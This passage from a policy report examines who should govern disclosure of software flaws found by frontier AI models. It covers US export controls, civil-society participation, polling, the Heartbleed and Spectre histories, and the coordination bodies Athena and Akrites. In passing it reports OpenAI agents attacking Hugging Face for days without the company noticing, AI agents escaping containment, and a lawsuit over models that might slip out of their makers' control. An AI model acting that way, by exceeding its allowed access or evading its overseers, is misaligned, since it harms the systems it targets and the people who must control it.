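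A government would not necessarily judge better. Officials have interests too, including an intelligence agency's interest in powerful hacking tools. But supporters of a blocking power need only a decision-maker who has no financial stake in the launch, can see the test results, and must answer to voters or courts. They don't need to show that officials are wiser than engineers. Under the June directive, the officials had no financial stake, but it is hard to tell whether they could see the test results, and they had to answer to a court only because a customer sued.

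The case for this power also requires showing that weaker measures are not enough. Liability would encourage developers to take care, but a clinic would first have to prove which model had helped its attacker, and compensation cannot reverse a death. Requests can fail, as the one to Amodei reportedly did, and the accord relies on goodwill. Some releases, perhaps very few, will be impossible to stop in time without an order. That is a good reason to have the power in law, but also to confine it to severe and urgent dangers, because liability and testing can deal with the rest.

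### The case against, and what a statute could fix

The most obvious danger is that an official will use the power arbitrarily or to retaliate. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Someone who knew this could see the June order as a continuation of that dispute.

The controls seem somewhat more likely to have been a response to a security concern than revenge. A major company had reported a real bypass, the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked it, and another developer limited its own launch at the government's request in the same month. But Lutnick never published reasons that would rule out revenge, and he did not impose controls on other models with the same demonstrated abilities.

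A statute could fix much of this. It could require the government to give written reasons, with any dangerous details in a secret annex that a judge can read, and it could apply one published test to every developer's models. To keep the process both fast and fair, it could let an order take effect within the hour but expire after, say, 14 days unless a court renewed it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under that rule the government would have had to defend them before a judge.

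None of the three bills would remove politics altogether, since all of them would leave the power in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* noted that under the July bill the secretary would also appoint the official in charge of frontier AI, without a Senate vote. A company may also give way before anyone issues an order, and a court can't review a concession that a company makes out of fear. Bove suggests that the risk of another shutdown threatened Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

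Critics also doubt that officials have the skill to judge these models. The June case gives them some support, because the government has never said whether it compared the model with weaker ones before acting, a basic test that Anthropic ran. But CAISI's specialists evidently can test safeguards, so the government may have consulted the wrong people. A law could require the specialists' findings before any order, but it couldn't immediately supply enough specialists. If Congress passed a licensing law without funding testers, model releases would be delayed because there wouldn't be enough staff to test them.

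Defenders outside the United States have the strongest complaint, and a domestic statute helps them least. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries when the order arrived. Nationality is a poor guide to danger. The directive barred a security engineer at BT, but in principle it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. The damage would also have reached the United States, because if that engineer can't search for a flaw in an open-source library, American hospitals that run the library keep the flaw too.

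The government could reply that its first duty is to its own citizens, and that neither it nor Anthropic can easily vet people in other countries. That is a fair reason for stricter checks on foreign applicants, but the June order contained no checks, only a ban with a licence procedure. Lutnick's exemption on 26 June let foreign employees of trusted partners use Mythos 5, so he evidently thought that approving an organisation could make up for not knowing each user's citizenship. Congress could write this into law by exempting vetted defenders wherever they are based, but it has little electoral reason to do so because the people who would benefit can't vote in US elections.

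## The case for and against a role for civil society

A security engineer at BT has no vote over the American officials who can switch off a model, and neither the engineer nor an American patient has a vote at the companies that build it. Civil society organisations could represent these people's interests to both the officials and the companies. People disagree about whether such organisations should have a formal role, partly because they have different roles in mind. For example, letting a non-profit check Anthropic's figures is a much smaller step than giving it a vote on who may use Mythos.

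### Four arguments for a role

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Decisions about disclosure and access can expose people to serious harm. Those people never agreed to the risk and can't easily avoid it. People in that position should have a say. | Someone should speak for them when companies and officials write the rules. |
| Knowledge | Good rules depend on facts about flaws, repairs and attacks. Outsiders learn some of these facts first. | Outsiders need a way to bring them in. |
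| Oversight | Companies and governments have interests that can conflict with users' safety. Neither reliably reveals its own mistakes. | Independent groups should have the means to check both. |
| Acceptance | Disclosure rules fail unless finders, maintainers and users follow them. People follow rules more readily if they could watch and influence the drafting. | Companies and governments should draft the rules in the open. |

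*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) makes the argument from risk forcefully. It begins with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that most people would refuse the bargain if they had a say. In polling Austin cites, 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

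The premise that needs most defence is that people at risk should have a say, which political philosophers call the all-affected principle. Taken literally, it gives almost everyone a say in almost everything, because most products put somebody at some risk. It is most persuasive when the risk is serious and hard to avoid, as it is for a patient whose clinic depends on Formreader. Even then, the say belongs to the patient, and a group such as Public Citizen, a US consumer-advocacy non-profit, can claim it only by showing that it speaks for patients.

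OpenAI's experience supports the argument from knowledge. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the company says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. Much of the complaint is allegation, but on this point the state is repeating OpenAI's account.

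Hugging Face is a company, so the case is better evidence for an open reporting channel than for giving non-profits a role in governance. But civil society groups can provide some of the facts needed to choose between a 30-day and a 90-day disclosure window. An open-source foundation can find out how many reports its maintainers can handle in a month, and a hospital association can find out how long its members take to install an update.

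AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* argues for oversight on the grounds that companies should not "assign and mark their own homework". The statement's signatories want the research behind AI policy to be independent of industry, and they want regulators and researchers to set the terms on which evaluators get data. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers companies' voluntary incident reports insufficient and wants reporting to be compulsory and backed by a power to investigate.

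Governments also need outside scrutiny. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration launched its clearinghouse without specifying how it would protect sensitive data or work with CISA's existing programmes. Outsiders can press the government on both questions without access to details of any vulnerability.

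Acceptance of the rules matters more in disclosure than in many fields, because a researcher who thinks a rule is unfair can ignore it and post the flaw online, as people once did on Bugtraq. Miriam Vogel, chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, told Tech Brew (2025) that Congress had been right to require a mixed membership, and that anything the committee produced would have the "buy-in" of civil society, universities and industry. This is weak evidence, because it comes from the committee's own chair, and agreement among members doesn't mean that everyone else will accept the result.

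In May 2024 a US Senate working group published an AI policy roadmap that it had drawn up in private. Within days, non-profits and academics issued a rival document with their own research and proposals, as Hendrix (2024) recounts in *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*. Secrecy clearly didn't win the senators acceptance, but openness might not have either, because the critics also disliked the roadmap's content.

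### Whom Americans trust

One of the best measures of public trust comes from Anthropic, which itself did badly in it. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. The pollster YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. The national margin of sampling error was 0.6 percentage points.

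Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. State and local governments scored 19%, while the federal government and international bodies each scored 20%. Independent experts did far better, at 43%, though still short of a majority. Respondents also chose the three measures that would do most to ensure AI served humanity:

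- 47% chose making AI companies legally liable for harm.
- 44% chose putting safety before growth.
- 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.
- 27% chose slowing AI development for safety.

The 29% figure may understate support for a watchdog, because it leaves out anyone who would welcome one but preferred three other measures. Although 71% wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, only 20% trusted the federal government to decide. Many people evidently want officials to act but don't trust them much, which is a reason to have someone watch those officials.

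The results are less helpful on civil society. Anthropic reported no trust figure for non-profits, and "independent experts" could mean university professors, government testers or the people who run FIRST's severity scale. It also reported no answers about how long a software flaw should stay secret, who should hear of one early or who should get a restricted model. Fieldwork ended about four months before Project Glasswing began, so few respondents would have had reason to think about these questions.

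The polling firm Verasight asked about a closer subject and found that 89% of Americans agreed that AI companies should have to publish the safety test results of their most powerful models. The same share wanted independent third parties to review those models. Republicans and Democrats barely differed on publication, at 88% and 90%. However, people readily agree to a proposal when a pollster mentions no drawbacks, and publishing a model's test results differs from publishing an unpatched flaw in Formreader.

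### Seeing flaws and writing rules

The most serious objection to wider participation is that sharing the details of an unpatched flaw with more people increases the danger. Each recipient could exploit the flaw, sell the details or have them stolen, and a small non-profit may protect its files less well than a bank does.

The premises are sound, but they count against including banks as well as charities. Suppose 200 organisations know about a flaw, and each has an independent 1-in-200 chance of leaking it before the patch. The chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Adding five non-profits with the same chance of leaking raises it to 64%. Cutting the list from 200 to 20 would lower the chance to under 10%, whichever organisations remained.

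More importantly, the conclusion covers too much. People can help to write the rules for handling flaws without seeing any flaws.

| Decision | Must participants see unpatched flaws? | Time available | Possible role for civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to repair one flaw | Yes | Days to months | The maintainer, with a coordinator if needed |
| Who hears of it early | Usually | Hours to days | Helping beforehand to write the criteria |
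| How long the disclosure window lasts | No | Months | Advice or a seat |
| What qualifies someone for a restricted model | No | Months | Advice or a seat |
| Whether a company kept its own rules | Seldom, once patches are out | After the event | Audit and publication |

Project Zero's talks with vendors about its deadlines and the FLARE-AI team's consultation both worked this way, and neither required giving participants a collection of other people's unpatched flaws.

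The separation isn't perfect, because people who set a deadline need to know how many flaws are waiting, how long repairs take and how often two finders discover the same flaw. Companies hold most of these numbers and can choose which to release. Totals like those on Anthropic's dashboard are usually enough, but they don't show which flaws a company has kept to itself. A few trusted reviewers would need more access than the public to check that in the company's private records.

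### Heartbleed, Spectre and Meltdown

Two famous disclosures show how limited circles work. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, resembled the one in Formreader. A computer could send a server a short message to repeat and overstate its length. The server did not check the length, and sent back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was nearby in its memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys.

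According to a timeline that the journalist Ben Grubb compiled for the *Sydney Morning Herald* in April 2014, a Google researcher had found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL by 21 March, and Google patched its own servers. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, knew by 31 March. Google told OpenSSL's developers only on 1 April. Akamai, another large carrier of web traffic, and Facebook also protected themselves before the public announcement on 7 April. Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo and Cisco were among those who learned of the flaw from that announcement.

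OpenSSL had planned to publish on 9 April. It moved the date forward after a Finnish security company, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently and a report reached OpenSSL through Finland's cybersecurity authority. Two discoveries so close together made a leak seem more likely.

Heartbleed apparently stayed secret for the 17 days before it was announced. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) found no sign of earlier attacks in the network traffic they examined, but attempts began within a day of the announcement. That traffic came from only a few networks, so they could have missed a careful attacker. The Canada Revenue Agency, which had no early warning, had about 900 people's social insurance numbers stolen in the first days after the announcement.

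Durumeric and colleagues, university researchers who were not part of the original circle, also showed that outsiders can speed up repairs once a flaw is public. Three weeks after the announcement, they emailed half the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, leaving the other half until later as a comparison. Within about a week, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second.

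The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for much longer. They let one program read another's data by exploiting work processors do in advance to save time. Google's Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple had time to prepare. That January, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had also warned the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government.

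The US government's response team learned of the flaws from public reports. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't warned the team because there was no sign that attackers had used the flaws. Smaller cloud companies such as Joyent had no warning, and neither did the volunteers who run OpenBSD, an operating system. The companies didn't tell CERT/CC either. Its first public notice advised people to replace their processors, and it soon changed this to installing updates. Users would have avoided that confusion if the companies had told CERT/CC earlier.

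In this case the flaws became public six days early. Linux developers had to make their fixes in public code, where outsiders noticed unusually urgent changes to how the system managed memory. A message from an AMD engineer gave them another clue. *The Register*, a technology news site, reported the outline on 2 January, and the companies published the next day. Nobody has shown that criminals used either flaw during the seven months of secrecy.

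Heartbleed and Spectre support the argument for secrecy, because limiting early knowledge of the flaws to small groups gave large companies time to protect many users. But these are only two cases, and an unnoticed leak would look like a success. Such groups sometimes fail to keep information secret. In 2012 Microsoft expelled the security company Hangzhou DPTech for breaking the secrecy agreement of a programme that gave selected firms details of flaws before patches came out. Sample attack code from the programme had appeared online.

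Insiders decided who would learn of Heartbleed and Spectre before the public, largely through business ties and personal contacts. Google gave Cloudflare's customers an advantage over Yahoo's by warning Cloudflare early, and Intel's partners had months to prepare that OpenBSD's users did not. A published rule could have added coordinators and volunteer-run systems to the list of those warned early without making it much longer. Civil society could help write such a rule without knowing about any undisclosed vulnerability.

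AI weakens the case for long secrecy in one respect. Heartbleed had at least two independent finders and Meltdown had three, all working without today's models. If finding a flaw now takes minutes, a group keeping it secret has less time before an outsider finds it too.

### Speed and expertise

That shrinking interval is also used to argue that decisions must be fast. In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed a letter calling for a surge in AI-powered defence. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reported their warning that defenders had only a narrow "window" before attacks became more sophisticated. The companies behind Akrites also wrote, in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that a machine can now find a serious flaw in a major open-source project in minutes, when it once took an expert weeks.

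If they are right, a committee that meets once a month should not decide when to release a patch. But the companies have allowed themselves plenty of time to change their rules. Anthropic announced its 30-day window 46 days before the change was due to take effect, and Project Zero announced its own 30-day deadline more than a year ahead. Either could have published a draft and invited public comments.

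The drawback of consultation is delay. If Anthropic had consulted for six months, serious flaws reported during that time would have stayed under the 90-day rule, and attackers might have found some of them. A company can reduce this risk by adopting a rule as a trial and inviting comments before making it permanent. Project Zero has already used a trial to introduce its practice of naming vendors early.

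Some decisions can't wait for public comment, but outsiders can examine them afterwards. Lutnick imposed the June export controls in an afternoon, but they lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department could have heard from customers and foreign defenders long before the controls ended.

The argument from expertise is that civic groups should leave judging disclosure rules to specialists, because bad rules can help attackers and most civic groups lack the technical knowledge to judge them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) offer a moderate version of this view in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China. They would assign responsibilities according to who controls a model, who has information about it and who can respond.

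Under the scheme proposed by Qiao and colleagues, governments set rules, companies reduce risks and keep records, and specialist bodies test and verify. The public, users and civil society provide "feedback and oversight" by reporting dangers and actual harms, through accessible channels that protect their privacy and give them a reply. This goes further than Google's thumbs-down button, but the public is still only consulted.

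Matching duties to abilities makes sense for repairing Formreader, but less so for deciding who helps write the rules. Groups without information get a small role, and then have little chance of getting information. Experts and civil society also overlap. FIRST is a non-profit, and many open-source foundations know more about their software than any AI developer does.

Some questions have no technical answer. An engineer can estimate how long a hospital and a bank each need to install an update, but if only one of them can have early notice, the choice depends on whose loss matters more.

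The expertise argument does identify a practical problem. A hospital association invited to comment on Anthropic's jailbreak scale would need someone who understood it, while the companies drafting it have whole teams who do. Without money for staff or advisers, a civic group could attend every meeting and still have no influence, which Arnstein would have called placation.

### Acting without an invitation

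Civil society groups have already become involved without waiting for a formal role. When AI companies warned about AI-driven attacks on infrastructure such as hospitals and water systems, Public Citizen accused them of resisting regulation and then asking for help against dangers they had helped to create. LawAI helped bring Representative Suhas Subramanyam together with a Hugging Face policy manager to discuss AI agents that had escaped containment. Lawmakers can put public pressure on a company, as Representative Josh Gottheimer did over Glasswing's secrecy terms.

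On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits went much further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

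- having AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that might slip out of their makers' control

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff can use that law only after losing money or property, which is hard to show for groups suing mainly over harm to others. Swenson reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from planned work to deal with the threat. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss when the California Medical Association sued the insurer Aetna, so the groups have a reasonable basis for suing. The groups also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community's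 health or enjoyment of life.

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (2026) draw heavily on the companies' own words in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning, in its filing to sell shares, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law required Anthropic to give investors that warning, and because the filing was public, the non-profits could use it too. This is good evidence for the oversight argument, since outsiders can do much more when someone else has already forced a company to disclose information.

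By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. The requested order would be a crude way to decide who gets access, because it could deny new models to approved defenders as well as to criminals, while leaving developers elsewhere free to release theirs. It also wouldn't settle how long a flaw should stay secret.

Lawsuits may influence companies before a judge rules. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Florida asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request was still pending in November, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to pause. Florida's attorney general also has public powers that a non-profit lacks.

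### Who speaks for the public

Some litigants want a freeze, but others object to a slowdown. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reported that AI users in Florida and California had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to slow down. These users and the non-profits, which say the companies are moving too fast, are both outsiders, and neither group can claim to speak for the public as a whole.

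Polls don't settle which camp is closer to public opinion. In the Anthropic survey, 27% put slowing development among their top three measures, while 63% in the polling Austin cites favoured a pause. Respondents to the first had to choose among desirable measures, and the second question tied the pause to safeguards, so each camp can cite a figure that supports its view.

Nobody elects most civic groups, and their members and funders may want different things from the clinic's patients. Giving such a group a seat could therefore give influence to another unaccountable organisation. Brechenmacher and Carothers (2018), in *Five Ways to Build Civil Society’s Legitimacy Around the World*, observe that people in power attack groups they find troublesome by asking what right unelected groups have to speak. The question can be reasonable even when the motive is hostile, and Brechenmacher and Carothers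 think groups can take steps to strengthen their legitimacy.

The signatories of the AI Now statement described their own views as those of "a limited few" because the organisers of an AI summit had invited only a small part of civil society. It would be unfair for organisers to choose a handful of groups and then dismiss them as unrepresentative.

Companies have no public mandate either. The Akrites letter names about 20 organisations, and only one of them, the Rust Foundation, is a non-profit, although another non-profit, the Linux Foundation, hosts the project. The companies take part because they have money and skills and their software is at stake, and nobody asks them to prove that they represent their customers.

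How much a group needs a mandate depends on what it does. A group that points out that a company has missed ten disclosure deadlines needs only to be accurate. A group that advises needs relevant knowledge and should disclose who funds it. A group that votes on who hears early about flaws, or who may use Mythos, needs a much stronger mandate, because its vote can impose a risk on people who never chose it. Open-source maintainers could elect a representative to cast such a vote. Patients have no comparable electorate, which is one reason some people prefer citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot from the public.

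## Independent bodies that coordinate or review disclosure

Several organisations independent of any single AI developer already coordinate disclosure, and demand for their help is growing. In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds said the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. By August, the team behind OpenSSL was getting about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026).

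### Why companies don't coordinate on their own

Suppose 20 companies scan open-source code for vulnerabilities, and a shared system for spotting duplicate reports would cost $1 million a year and save each company $200,000. Together they would save $4 million, but none would spend $1 million to save $200,000, and each would rather the others paid. Maintainers would benefit too, but they have no money to contribute.

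Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees the same problem in AI companies' safety policies. The policies focus on prevention, such as testing models before release, and largely neglect how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed. Everyone benefits from being prepared, but a company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost itself. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Each company is less willing to invest in preparing when it is unsure what others will do.

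Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of plans for specific emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. For example, the authority might compare plans for a scenario in which details of an unpatched flaw leak the day before the fix is due, and find that every organisation expects another to warn hospitals. Companies could post bonds and lose them if they failed to act as promised.

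The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha focuses mainly on large AI failures rather than ordinary software bugs. The argument still applies well to disclosure, as the duplicate reports to Linux show. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and set the audit rules. Mengesha lists civil society among the groups that need to coordinate, but not among those that would file plans.

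The table compares five bodies that have actually operated.

| Body | Who sits on it | Who pays | What it may see | What it decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | University staff | Mostly the US government | Unpatched flaws that people report to it | When to publish its own notices | Vulnerability notes |
| CVE Program's board | Companies, agencies, universities, individual experts | CISA | Mainly catalogue policy, not unpatched flaws | Rules for the catalogue; its own new members | CVE records; meeting summaries |
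| Akrites | Companies and the Rust Foundation | Members, with seed money from a Linux Foundation fund | Unpatched flaws in open-source software | How to bring fixes to maintainers | Has promised to release its software |
| Athena | Chainguard and its partner companies | Chainguard, which also sells the fixed versions | Unpatched flaws that members submit | Who gets details early | Patches for old versions; totals |
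| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025 | Officials and private experts | Department of Homeland Security | What companies and agencies chose to share | Findings and recommendations, none binding | Reports on major incidents |

### The CERT Coordination Center

In November 1988 a worm written by a graduate student disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and their operators had no central place to go for help. The Pentagon's research agency responded by setting up CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC has since handled cases that a finder and a vendor can't settle alone, because the vendor doesn't answer or because the flaw affects many vendors. Vendors have a reason to reply because CERT/CC can publish a flaw, although it can't order anyone to fix it.

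CERT/CC's coordinators are neither vendors nor officials, so they have no product to protect and no espionage mission. They also don't represent anyone. Formreader's maintainer, for example, can ask them for help but has no vote on how long they keep a flaw secret.

They also depend on government money, which limits their independence. CISA had sponsored the centre's VINCE platform, and when the agency replaced it, the university lost its role in CISA's cases. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Akrites is building its own platform on VINCE.

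### The CVE Program

The CVE catalogue nearly lost its funding. MITRE, a non-profit that manages research centres for the US government, has run the catalogue since 1999 under federal contracts. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its current contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment.

The CVE Board could vote on the format of CVE numbers but had no control over the catalogue's funding. After a year of planning, some of its members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to end the catalogue's dependence on a single government. The catalogue has continued past the 11-month extension, but CISA still sponsors it.

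The board has seats for academics and independent experts, making it one of the few bodies here where someone who is neither a vendor nor an official can vote. Non-profits also have more direct power as numbering authorities. For example, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation decides which flaws in software written in Erlang and related programming languages get a CVE number. *Our self() Defense* (Janowski, 2026) reports that the monthly total rose from one CVE in January to 80 in August. Two people did much of the work, at a pace Janowski calls unsustainable, while the foundation rebuilt its tools and applied for a grant.

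### Athena

Poireault counted at least five private efforts to secure open-source software, all announced within about two months in 2026. Chainguard launched Athena in June. Its security chief told Poireault that banks with access to frontier models were finding flaws they weren't equipped to fix. If one of those banks found the flaw in Formreader, Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* suggests that Athena would handle it like this:

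1. The bank submits the flaw through an encrypted portal.
2. Chainguard checks for duplicates, traces when the mistake entered the code and builds a fixed version in secret.
3. Athena's members can use the fixed version for 30 days before disclosure.
4. Security companies receive details so that they can block attacks on their customers' networks.
5. Chainguard passes the fix to Akrites, which takes it to Formreader's maintainer. If only old versions have the flaw, Chainguard publishes the patch itself.

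The maintainer comes last in this sequence, after the bank, Chainguard and the security companies, whereas CERT/CC's guide starts with a private message to the maintainer. Chainguard can reasonably answer that many maintainers are unreachable or overwhelmed, and that a clinic with no security staff benefits when its network provider blocks an attack. But the clinic is protected this way only if one of its suppliers belongs to the scheme, and the members with early access to the fixed version include some of the world's largest banks.

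Chainguard decides which security companies get details of each flaw. According to its *Expanding Athena*, each company describes the software it cares about, the kinds of flaw it can block and how much notice it needs. A person at Chainguard reviews the description before any details go out, and a filter then matches each flaw to the companies that can use the details. This limits who learns about a flaw much better than sending everything to every member would. None of the 28 listed members is an open-source foundation or a consumer group.

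Athena has collected flaws much faster than it has disclosed them. By early July it had processed more than 40,000 findings, 42% of them critical or high in severity. In June, Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* quoted Chainguard's Dan Lorenc as expecting the first coordinated disclosures in about a month, but they began on 28 September. According to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Chainguard chose about 50 low-risk findings for the first batch, all already fixed in the latest versions of the software. It wanted to see what went wrong before moving on to thousands more.

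Starting small was sensible, and even these disclosures are useful. When a project fixes a flaw without requesting a CVE number, scanning tools have nothing to match, so a clinic running an old version may never learn that it is exposed. But Athena's public record so far mostly covers flaws collected and patches built. Chainguard now advertises 21,175 "validated zero days" without saying how many of the fixes maintainers have adopted.

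### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June, promising maintainers a shared response team and a single disclosure process in place of many uncoordinated reports. Chainguard expects that even well-run disclosure might reach only half of the projects. It argues that a fix meant for everyone shouldn't depend on one vendor, so it hands the last stage to Akrites.

Each member contributes between one and ten engineers and pays a fee based on its membership tier. Seed money comes from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI for Alpha-Omega and a sister initiative. It is fair for companies whose models generate so many reports to help pay for handling them, but they are also funding the body that will decide how to deal with their own findings,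 a conflict of interest that a non-profit host doesn't remove.

The Rust Foundation is the only founder of Akrites that isn't a company. Others can join if they contribute engineers or money, which would be hard for a patients' group or for Formreader's maintainer. Akrites mentions civil society in its launch letter as a partner in getting patches installed, but does not offer it a share in decisions.

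By August, Akrites had a first draft of its tools and had received thousands of reports. About 30% were duplicates, and merging them would reduce the number of reports maintainers have to handle. Poireault reported that the platform would open in September and that Akrites would later release it for anyone to use. In November, Chainguard was still describing Akrites as "spinning up" its response team. Athena's most dangerous findings go through Akrites, so a slow start could delay the handling of serious flaws.

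Akrites has also promised to be the "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that nobody looks after. Eli Schwartz, an open-source developer, had heard that it would override any project that didn't fix its software fast enough. Wheeler (2026) replied on a security mailing list by quoting the launch announcement, which says fixes will go back to each project on its maintainers' terms. This addresses the rumour, but Akrites still has to decide when a maintainer counts as absent. Formreader's maintainer, for example, might be on holiday for a month. The announcement does not set a waiting period or offer an appeal.

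### The body Anthropic suggested for Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might be best placed to continue the work in the medium term. Anthropic didn't commit to creating this body or specify who would sit on it, who would pay for it or what it would decide.

Eight months later, no such body is known to have taken over any part of Glasswing, although Akrites and the government's Gold Eagle have taken on some of the coordination. Neither decides who may use Mythos, and Anthropic still makes most of those decisions. A body that took over those decisions would need rules about its membership, because a bank that already had Mythos could gain by keeping a rival out.

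The Cryptography Incident Review Group only gives advice, but it is closer to an independent body than Akrites or Athena. Its quick assessment of the lattice results suggests that independent experts can keep up with such findings, at least on a single case.

### More delay and more leaks?

The main objection to creating another body is that it adds a step before a flaw is repaired and more people who could leak it. The response to the PHP flaws in October 2026 shows both dangers.

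*PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how flaws in PHP became public before the planned release of the fix. Calif had reported one of the flaws on 11 August, Wiz reported on 24 August, and OpenAI sent further ways to attack it on 18 September. On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers leaked. PHP's maintainers brought the release forward by a day, although distributors were still preparing their packages. Half an hour later, Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake. The next morning, more than six hours before the planned release, Chainguard published software containing the fix, which it had received in confidence as a distributor.

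Lorenc said Chainguard had acted because attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation called the release a unilateral breach of the embargo, the agreement to keep the flaws secret until a set time. It also said it had found no working public exploit. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) also argued that the reports of exploits didn't justify an early release. But *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies had seen attempted attacks before the patches came out. Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Attempted attacks can fail, so Lorenc and the foundation may both have been right about the facts.

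They disagreed about what kind of evidence should end an embargo. Mengesha's registry is meant to settle questions like this in advance. If every distributor had agreed that, say, two independent reports of attempted attacks would trigger an immediate release, Chainguard would not have had to decide alone.

Akrites accepts that every additional holder of an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, but sees this as a reason to have one trusted place for reports. Dozens of companies already scan the same libraries, so a shared body could reduce the number of people who need to know. This is a good answer if the new body replaces other channels. If the Formreader flaw goes from a bank to Athena, its security partners, Akrites and finally the maintainer, many more people will know about it than if the bank had written to the maintainer directly. Five private efforts alongside Gold Eagle make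 it harder to limit how many people know.

Others think secrecy has lost much of its value. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) that attackers can use their own models to find flaws. Corbet, a veteran Linux journalist, worries that Akrites' emphasis on confidentiality could slow repairs and make things worse.

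The PHP case partly supports them, since Lorenc's team found the same flaws in one night using a frontier model. But the team found them after a researcher had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, so keeping quiet about where to look still had some value. This also counts against Project Zero's practice of naming affected products early. However, PHP is such an obvious target that attackers might have searched it without any hint.

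Fixes can also be delayed when no outside body is involved. An audit had identified one of the PHP flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that PHP's security team worked by consensus, struggled to choose between fixes that might break other software, and repeatedly stopped and restarted work over several months. A coordinator could have found more engineers or pressed for a decision, but it could also have lengthened the delay if its members had also needed to approve the fix.

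A firm time limit keeps coordination from dragging on. Linux distributors have long shared unpatched flaws through a private mailing list that allows at most 14 days of secrecy. Akrites could set a similar limit and publish how often it was exceeded, without revealing any unpatched flaw.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

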